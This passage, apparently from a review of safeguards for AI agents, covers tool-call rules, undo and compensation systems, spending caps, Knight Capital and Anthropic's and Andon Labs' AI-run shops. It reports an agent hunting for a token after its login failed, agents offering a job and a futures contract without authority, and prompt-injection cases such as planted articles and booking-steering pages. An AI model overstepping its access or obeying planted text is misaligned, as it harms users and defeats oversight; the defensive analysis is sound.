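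Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that work in a web browser, which checks the messages the browser sends to websites. Whatever clicks lead to a payment, the browser has to send the bank a message, and a rule can apply to that message. Each website's developers must supply information about what its messages mean, and somebody still has to turn what the user asked for into rules on those messages. CaMeL also relies on tools with clear meanings, since its plan is a program that calls them by name.

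### Permitted calls with harmful content

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still do damage. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to search for news and email someone a summary. If an attacker wrote one of the articles, the summary may include false claims or a link to a fraudulent site. The agent has used the right tool and emailed the right person, so no rule on the recipient would block the message.

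Hiding tools doesn't help here either. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, keep a risky tool out of the agent's list until the task requires it and a trusted step, such as user confirmation, has authorised it. An agent asked only to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one. In their tests, this stopped every planted instruction aimed at a hidden tool. But they say the method doesn't prevent an authorised tool from being misused or given bad arguments. It also fails completely if planted text can forge the authorisation.

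Some attacks only influence a choice that the user has left to the agent. For example, text on a hotel's page might lead the agent to book that hotel over a better one. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo tests, arguing that even a person couldn't detect them and that whoever controls the page could change the facts on it. That is a fair reason not to blame Progent, but its 1.0% result leaves out a type of attack that rules on tool calls can't stop.

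Checking where text came from can catch some of what rules on tools and recipients miss. Kim and colleagues' system keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that holds the user's permissions, and guards against its use in sensitive calls. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it. The share of tasks that agents completed while resisting attacks doubled from 27.84%, but only to 55.67%.

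## Systems that let an agent's actions be undone

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the agent act first and a person judge the outcome. It is often easier to see that a folder now holds the wrong files than to predict what a script will do by reading it. Progent and CaMeL, by contrast, allow or block a tool call before anyone has seen its result. People who approve commands in Claude Code must also decide before seeing the result, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

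This makes sense only if someone can reverse a bad outcome or the damage stays small. GoEX, software that runs agents' actions, has a mechanism for each case.

One mechanism is undo, which lets GoEX delete a Slack message that the agent posted and the user didn't want. Some services offer no undo, but GoEX may be able to create one, for instance by saving a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. Old copies take up storage, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving the state only between groups. A user can also ask for a task to be all-or-nothing, so that if any step fails, GoEX restores the state from before the first step.

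The other mechanism, damage confinement, covers actions that nobody can undo. The user decides in advance how much harm is tolerable and restricts the agent's access to match. Someone might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account, or let it read email but not send any. This is least privilege, so a system with undo still needs access limits, though for fewer actions.

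Judging an agent's actions by their results works less well when a bad result takes time to appear. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can arrive after other work has built on the mistake.

### A definition of reversible

The plain meanings of reversible, compensable and irreversible have formal counterparts in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026). Write s for the state of the world before an action a, and a(s) for the state after it. The action is reversible if there is a second action b such that

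b(a(s)) = s

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR* that, in older research on automated planning, an action may be undone by a sequence of actions. If no action or sequence can undo it, its effects can at best be compensated for, and Zhai and colleagues count it as irreversible if compensation would be prohibitively expensive.

Whether a tool call can be undone depends on the state of the system before the call. An agent that creates a file can usually restore the earlier state by deleting it. But if the new file replaced an old one with the same name, deleting it doesn't bring the old one back.

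Zhai and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can't remove the harm from an unwanted action it has already taken. For example, better planning can't recall a delivered email. The harm can be reduced only by changing the tools, such as adding a free cancellation period to a booking service, or by having the agent leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last.

Before language models were used as agents, researchers tried to train agents to avoid actions they couldn't undo. Some methods taught agents to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave, while others penalised them for actions that made otherwise reachable states unreachable.

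A designer could instead block every action that can't be adequately undone. Kang and colleagues tested such a gate on the simulated customer-service benchmark that supplied the tablet case. For each proposed change, the gate looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it and scores how fully each step would restore the earlier state. The sequence is scored by its worst step, and the gate blocks the change if that score is below 0.8.

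The gate improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. It raised the scores of four fairly weak models on airline bookings by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models usually did worse with it. On retail tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because customers often request actions that are hard to reverse, and an agent that refuses to take them fails the task. The score doesn't measure prevented harm, so the gate may have had benefits that the test missed.

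### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

Compensation has a long history in database research. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job split into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, where each step has a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If every step succeeds, the job is finished. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

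T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent arranges a trip to a conference:

1. It books a flight for $420.
2. It books a hotel for $360, a rate the travel site gives only to customers with a flight.
3. It tries to buy a conference ticket, but the conference has sold out.
4. It cancels the hotel, for a fee of $40.
5. It cancels the flight, for a fee of $75.

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the flight first, the site might withdraw the discount and charge the full price for the room. Even if the agent cancels in the right order, the user has paid $115 and has no trip. The bookings may also have affected other people in the meantime, such as a traveller who found the hotel full.

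The agent could have avoided the fees by checking for tickets before booking anything, since checking is free. Choosing the order of the purchases is harder. A nonrefundable ticket should come last, when the rest of the trip is certain, but here the ticket was also the purchase most likely to fail, which is a reason to buy it first.

A cancellation can also fail, for instance if the hotel's website is down, so the system needs a record of which steps are complete and which compensations still have to run. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Leymann and colleagues (2026) use software that keeps this record in a log and can be added to existing agents without changing their code. They report that on complex problems it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both time and the amount of text processed, than methods that ask a language model to work out the recovery.

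Users also change their minds partway through a task. If the user moves the trip by a week after the agent has booked everything, Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the earliest booking that no longer fits, reverse that booking and everything after it, and keep what came before. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The rule can still cancel a later booking that would have fitted the new dates.

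### STRATUS: undoing repairs that don't help

Engineers who run large online services often have to repair a system while it is failing, and a bad repair can make the failure worse. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a system of agents that makes these repairs without human involvement and undoes the ones that don't work.

STRATUS has four agents. One detects a failure and another diagnoses it, and the software gives both read-only access to the system. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses it if necessary. Only one agent may make changes at a time, so the undo agent never has to separate two sets of changes.

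The mitigation agent works in transactions, groups of commands that STRATUS keeps or undoes as a unit. A transaction can contain at most 20 commands, which limits how far a repair can go before a check. STRATUS first records the state of the system and its severity, a number that measures how badly the system is failing:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

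The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. After the last command, STRATUS measures the severity again. It keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes the whole repair.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while part of the service is switched off, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 24, then to 30. STRATUS restores the earlier state, and the severity returns to 15. A rule that checked every command separately would also have stopped the successful upgrade, because its first step raised the severity.

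STRATUS keeps a stack of the commands it runs during a repair, each stored with the earlier state of whatever it changed. To undo the repair, the undo agent works back from the newest entry, as in a saga. It is called an agent, but it only follows the stack and makes no judgments.

Undoing changes is relatively easy for STRATUS because it works on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. An engineer describes the desired state, and Kubernetes makes the changes needed to reach it. Undoing a change mostly means giving Kubernetes the old description again. STRATUS refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, much as Railway's soft delete keeps a volume for 48 hours.

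Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud services, then removed parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undoing the failed repair | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

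Retrying hardly helped unless STRATUS first undid the failed repair, because each bad repair left the system harder to fix. With undo, the agent could try up to nine more repairs from the same starting point, and it retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems. Undo tripled the number of problems solved, from 3 to 9 of 13, although reversibility is usually a safety measure that reduces how much useful work an agent does. The best rival agent solved 6, in about a quarter of the time STRATUS took and at about a quarter of the cost. The test was small, but the improvement from undo is hard to explain by luck alone.

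On ITBench, a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved 9 (50%), while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is weaker than it looks because in eight problems the simulated fault disappeared whenever the affected program restarted, so STRATUS could restart programs one by one until the failure went away. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that restarting programs may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

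They also prove that the severity never rises above its starting level, but only in the states between transactions. Customers would still notice the severity of 30 during the faulty upgrade. The proof also assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is hard in practice when a program keeps its own data or deals with outside services. The severity formula covers only alerts, service guarantees and unhealthy machines, so the rule would probably keep a command that exposed private records.

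Nobody seems to have published results from STRATUS on a live commercial service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Holding actions back

Nobody can undo a message that someone has read, but software can delay sending it. Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent edits copies of the user's files, while its messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks all of the changes and waiting actions together. If they pass, it updates the real files and carries out the waiting actions. If they don't, it discards them all.

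Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single tool call shows. Suppose an agent investigates a service failure by reading a log that contains a password, then summarises the log and posts the summary to colleagues on Slack. Each step is reasonable on its own. A filter that looks for the password in the final message may miss it if the agent has reworded or encoded it. Cordon records the sources of each result, so it can detect that the message derives from a log containing a secret.

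Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each designed to contain a violation of this kind. Cordon caught all 45 violations before anything took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences caught 14. The researchers built both the workflows and those checks, so the margin is probably larger than it would be in an independent test. Tasks also finished about a quarter faster with Cordon, not counting time spent waiting for approvals.

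An outbox can't help when the agent needs a reply to continue. In the conference trip, the agent can only learn that the tickets have sold out by trying to buy one or asking the seller, and it can't receive a hotel confirmation while the booking is still in the outbox. Once Cordon releases an action, the only remedy is compensation.

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves restorable versions of an agent's whole environment, including some state on remote services. A user or the agent can return to a saved version, or start a second copy from it to try a different approach. The paper reports that agents did better on tasks because they could explore alternatives, and that the system added little delay.

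Rolling back an agent's memory along with its environment may lead it to make the same mistake again, but an agent that keeps its memory may act as if its deleted work still exists. Planarian therefore gives the agent information about what has been restored and how earlier attempts ended. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment, then adds a separate record of the failed attempts.

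In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The model judged that it would have been in 35 runs, and that in 56 the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Someone also has to notice the error. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of these runs, and no response removed the problem. The sample contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered.

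### How many tools and systems offer an undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes so that a company can decide which ones may run without approval.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading an order | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
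| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | A booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can enter an account | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can restore or compensate | Emailing a home address to a stranger | Never without a person |

In a classification of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, about 62% change nothing. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. These figures describe the tools available, not how often agents use them. Anthropic judged just 0.8% of about a million real tool calls to be irreversible.

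The classifications are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drew them up with help from an AI system, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools. His ratings matched the original class for 75 of the 148 he rated. He put 67 in a higher class, meaning harder to undo, and only 6 in a lower one. This suggests that the original classes overstated how easily the tools' actions could be undone. But the review is a weak check, because for 139 of the tools Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Some disagreements arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether a change that also notifies someone counts as disclosure.

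Waghmare and Sufi found that knowing which actions are reversible did not reduce approval requests compared with a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. On records of 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have required 1,904 approvals and the rule 1,895. Their system covered all 29 attacks and the rule covered 18, but all of the difference came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

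Two broader counts seem to contradict each other on how common rollback is in agent systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, most of them about agents that keep memories and other records between tasks, and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 50 systems for running agents and found some form of rollback or undo in 34 of the 38 that people use in practice.

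The difference comes partly from what each review covers. A coding tool with file checkpoints counts in the second review, while a paper on agent memory seldom needs checkpoints. Both reviews found few systems that can reverse effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues include systems that only correct an agent's own memory in their 27, and write that reversing outside effects is rarer still. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, 2 of the 38 practical systems offered compensating actions. So did 6 of the 12 research systems, but 11 of those 12 had been tested only on benchmarks.

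One reason for the shortage may be that the company running the agent can't add compensating actions on its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding control to support, because the tools have to provide a compensating action for each change they make. For example, an agent can cancel a flight only if the airline offers cancellation.

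### Why an undo can fail

Waghmare and Sufi call an action restorable only if it meets three conditions that the equation b(a(s)) = s leaves out. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it works for, must already have the authority to restore that state. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

GoEX's example of a deleted Slack message fails the last condition if anyone outside has read the message. The channel looks the same as before, but the reader still knows what the message said. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. Deleting the message may still be worthwhile because it limits how many more people see it.

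Other people may also change what an agent changed before its action is undone. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers tried to reverse the agent's edit in three ways. Restoring the old file erased the colleague's work. A more cautious method, which reversed the edit only if the file hadn't changed since, left the agent's edit in place. A merge, which compares the versions paragraph by paragraph, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

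Similar errors occurred with other tools. In one case, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. A test that only compares the final state with the original would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest commit instead removed a colleague's later commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

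Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an action. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists payment systems and mailboxes among the things an agent's rollback doesn't restore. Suppose the agent pays Harlow Print's $480 invoice and then crashes, and the software restarts it from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent sees the invoice as unpaid and pays it again.

Ordinary programs prevent duplicate payments by sending an identifier with each request and reusing it when they retry, so that the payment system can ignore the repeat. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model writes the request afresh each time. It might describe the payment as "March printing" on the first attempt and "Harlow invoice, March" on the retry. If the software calculates the identifier from the request, the identifiers won't match and both payments will go through. An identifier based on the invoice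 number would avoid this. So would a list of completed payments stored outside the checkpoint, if the software checks it before every retry.

Undoing an action also requires permissions, which can conflict with least privilege. To reverse the creation of a database table, the agent must be allowed to delete tables, which is dangerous the rest of the time. The short-lived tokens that might have protected PocketOS could also expire before anyone notices the mistake and tries to undo it. A separate program could hold the undo permissions and use them only on changes listed in its log, so that the agent never needs them.

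Even an authorized undo may not work as documented. Waghmare and Sufi found that Git's usual way of undoing a commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved plain text in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure beforehand. It also advises identifying, before a new version of an agent goes live, which actions rollback can't reverse, and putting stricter controls on those.

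## Spending caps: Knight Capital's trading program and Anthropic's AI-run shop

Once an agent has paid a stranger, the money may be impossible to recover. A spending cap limits the possible loss in advance.

### How much a capped agent can spend

Let c be the most that an agent may spend per transaction, r the number of transactions it can make per hour, T the number of hours before someone notices a problem, and B a cap on its total spending. The agent can then spend at most

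min(B, c × r × T)

Suppose an agent that buys office supplies can spend up to $50 per purchase and make 20 purchases an hour. It starts ordering things nobody needs, and no one checks for 12 hours. Without a total cap, it can spend 50 × 20 × 12 = $12,000. At that rate, a total cap of $1,000 would stop it after an hour.

A total cap is the better protection for an agent that runs overnight, because the $1,000 figure, unlike the $12,000 one, doesn't depend on when somebody looks. A cap that resets is weaker, since a limit of $1,000 a day would let the agent spend $7,000 in a week, or $2,000 in the two hours around midnight.

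Separate caps also add up. Thirty agents capped at $1,000 each can spend $30,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. This could easily happen in a single evening if they all run on the same model and read the same misleading web page. A shared cap of $5,000 would limit the total, but if it were the only cap, one faulty agent could spend it all and leave the other 29 unable to work. With both caps, a faulty agent can spend at most $1,000 of the shared $5,000.

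A shared cap needs a counter that checks the balance and deducts the payment in a single step. Otherwise, if $50 remains and thirty agents check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough for a $50 purchase and together they spend $1,500.

Companies can already buy controls of this kind. *Finance for companies that run on agents*, a sales page from the payment card and expense software company Ramp, shows an office-manager agent with a budget of $10,000 a week and five approved merchants. A person has to approve any payment above $500. The agent could still spend the whole budget at those merchants without approval by making twenty payments of $500.

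### A legal cap on automated trading

American stockbrokers have had to cap their automated orders since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for firms that can send orders directly to a stock exchange. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these firms to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds apply to each customer's total and the firm's own total, so checking only the size of each order isn't enough.

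The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders outside sensible limits on price and size. The rule, as published at GovInfo, requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

SEC staff guidance from 2014 leaves the threshold amounts to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A threshold can comply with the rule and still allow a loss that most people would consider enormous.

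### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The program, called SMARS, took customers' orders and sent them to the market in smaller pieces. An order to buy 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending pieces once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

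In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Seven servers handled the first orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending pieces of orders that were already complete.

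Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS traded more than 397 million shares in over 4 million transactions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in another 74 stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to deliver. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The average transaction was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of them through. The damage came from the number of transactions, which averaged nearly 1,500 a second.

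Knight had several limits and checks, but none of them stopped the orders.

| Limit or check | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Power Peg's counter | Knight had moved it in 2005 |
| Checks on incoming orders | They came before SMARS, and the error arose inside SMARS |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover orders received before the market opened, such as these 212 |
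| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Nothing connected it to the program that sent orders |
| PMON, a program for monitoring positions | It relied on people to watch it and couldn't block an order |
| Automatic shutdown after a set loss | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

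The $2 million limit would have been low enough to contain the losses if a system had enforced it. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it had sold. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. A firm of Knight's size would need a much higher limit for its whole business, but at that rate even a $100 million limit connected to SMARS would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

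From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in the account. PMON didn't display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

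Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty program. Its engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. T in the formula therefore has to run until somebody stops the spending, which may be long after somebody notices it.

Knight's orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up over half of the trading, so some people got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. An enforced limit would have reduced this harm too by stopping the orders that caused it.

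According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the agency's first case under the rule. Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix the problem. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added controls to that system but didn't consider whether its other systems needed controls too.

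### What carries over to AI agents

SMARS was trading software with no language model. It followed fixed instructions, some of which Knight had forgotten about. An AI agent can go wrong in other ways, such as misreading a request or following a planted instruction, but a payment system can enforce a cap regardless of why the agent is overspending.

Many companies could repeat the mistake Knight made with PMON. A spending cap has to refuse payments automatically, because a page that shows each agent's spending, or an email that warns when a budget is nearly gone, helps only if somebody reads it and acts in time.

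Where in the process a check happens also matters. Knight checked orders before SMARS divided them up, and SMARS then multiplied them. Suppose a company checks that a user's request is for no more than $500 of supplies, then lets the agent make the purchases. If the agent misreads a confirmation page and orders everything four times, it could spend $2,000 on a request that passed the check. Putting the cap on the card itself would prevent this, because every purchase has to go through the card.

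Unlike SMARS, an agent can also look for another way to act when something blocks it. The agent at PocketOS searched a computer for a token when its own login failed. An agent with a capped card might likewise find an uncapped one saved in a browser, so the cap has to cover every way of paying that the agent can reach.

### Claude's shop in Anthropic's office

A software fault caused Knight's loss, but an agent can also lose money gradually while its software works as intended. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and nicknamed the agent Claudius.

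Claudius had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version of the instructions has a placeholder instead of the starting balance, and Anthropic charts the losses without giving a total.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. Claudius also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius therefore had no opportunity to send a large sum to a fraudulent supplier, and it lost money through small decisions that were part of its job.

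Many of those decisions concerned discounts. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes on Slack and lowering prices it had already quoted to other people. It gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who, according to one of them, made up 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

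Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.50 and sells for $3. A 25% discount cuts the price to $2.25, so the shop loses 25 cents on each one. A spending cap doesn't detect the loss because it applies to the shop's purchases, not its sales, and the purchase of the drink looks normal.

The shop's value fell most sharply after Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without first checking what the cubes would cost. A cap on order size would have reduced this loss. A checkout rule against selling below cost would have prevented it, but would also have stopped the shop from cutting the price of food that was about to expire.

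Neither limit would have helped Claudius earn the profits it missed. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost about $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

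### Newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive

The shop improved in its second phase, and money-losing weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

Several things changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering something unusual. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices and waiting times increased but were more realistic.

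Claudius could now use a web browser to compare suppliers, but Anthropic still gave it no way to pay them, so that a person would check each purchase. This is stricter than a spending cap, since Claudius can't spend anything on its own. It also means the results can't show how the shop would have done if Claudius had been able to pay suppliers itself.

Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop lost the full value of the sale on each of these. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same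 model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The report also shows why ordinary software, not the model, should keep the total that a spending cap depends on. In one motivational message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. An error of about $64 hardly matters in that message, but it could make a spending cap unreliable.

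Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the reporters quickly manipulated the agent into giving away its goods and buying a PlayStation and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the newsroom machine lost hundreds of dollars and went bankrupt. The small budget limited the loss, but the agent spent none of it on anything the business needed.

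### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs then gave agents much more money. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had a company credit card. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only two parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and to make a profit. Luna chose the shop's stock, prices and design, and hired two people to work there.

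Luna stayed within its budget but lost money. It ordered too many scented candles, the mistake named in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna took his soda order by telephone, at first thought he wanted a lollipop, and completed the sale more slowly than a person could have.

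The shop's revenue was also far below the cost of running the AI model. A company that caps an agent's purchases may forget this cost, since the bill comes from the model's developer rather than from a supplier. An agent that compares prices all night can use up a lot of money without buying anything.

The Andon Café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, has had similar trouble. Its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. After two weeks, Mona had less than $5,000 left of a $21,000 budget, although most of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). At the time, the café had an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the AI. By November, it made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, according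 to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's purchases, some of which made no sense. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

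A spending cap couldn't have distinguished these orders from good ones, because eggs and tomatoes are normal purchases for a café, and these came from normal suppliers at modest prices. A lower cap would have reduced the number of wasted eggs, but it would also have limited how much coffee the café could buy. A rule that blocked the eggs would have to consider the café's equipment, and nobody is likely to write such a rule before the first delivery arrives.

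These are single businesses, and Andon Labs chose them to find out where agents fail. The founders said from the start that they didn't expect Andon Market to make much money. Many human-run shops and cafés also lose money in their first months, and there was no similar human-run shop for comparison. The losses are weak evidence about how well agents can run businesses, but they show that an agent can waste its budget without exceeding it.

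### Debts and harms that a cap doesn't count

A cap limits the money that leaves an account, but a business can end up owing money without having paid anything. During Project Vend's second phase, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for onions that he would buy in January. Cash liked the idea and proposed terms for 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. If the market price in January was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, he would pay the shop.

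Signing this contract would have cost nothing, so no spending cap would have blocked it. With a market price of p dollars a pound, the shop would then have owed

400 × (p − 0.65)

At $2 a pound, this is $540, about twice the $260 the onions were worth at the agreed price. The debt has no upper limit because the price of onions has none. A cap on the shop's account would only have stopped it from paying what it owed. The contract would also have been illegal, since a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed this out.

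After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius also offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to employ anyone, and it dropped the idea when a colleague objected. If someone had accepted such an offer and done the work, Anthropic might have faced a claim for unpaid wages, however little money was in the shop's account.

A customer who pays in advance also creates an obligation for the seller. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that a customer of the Stockholm café paid Mona $952 for 300 codes to give away, each good for one cup of coffee. The payment raised the café's balance at once, but the café then owed 300 coffees, for which it had received about $3.17 each. If a cup cost more than that to make, Mona had agreed to a loss that would appear only as people used the codes.

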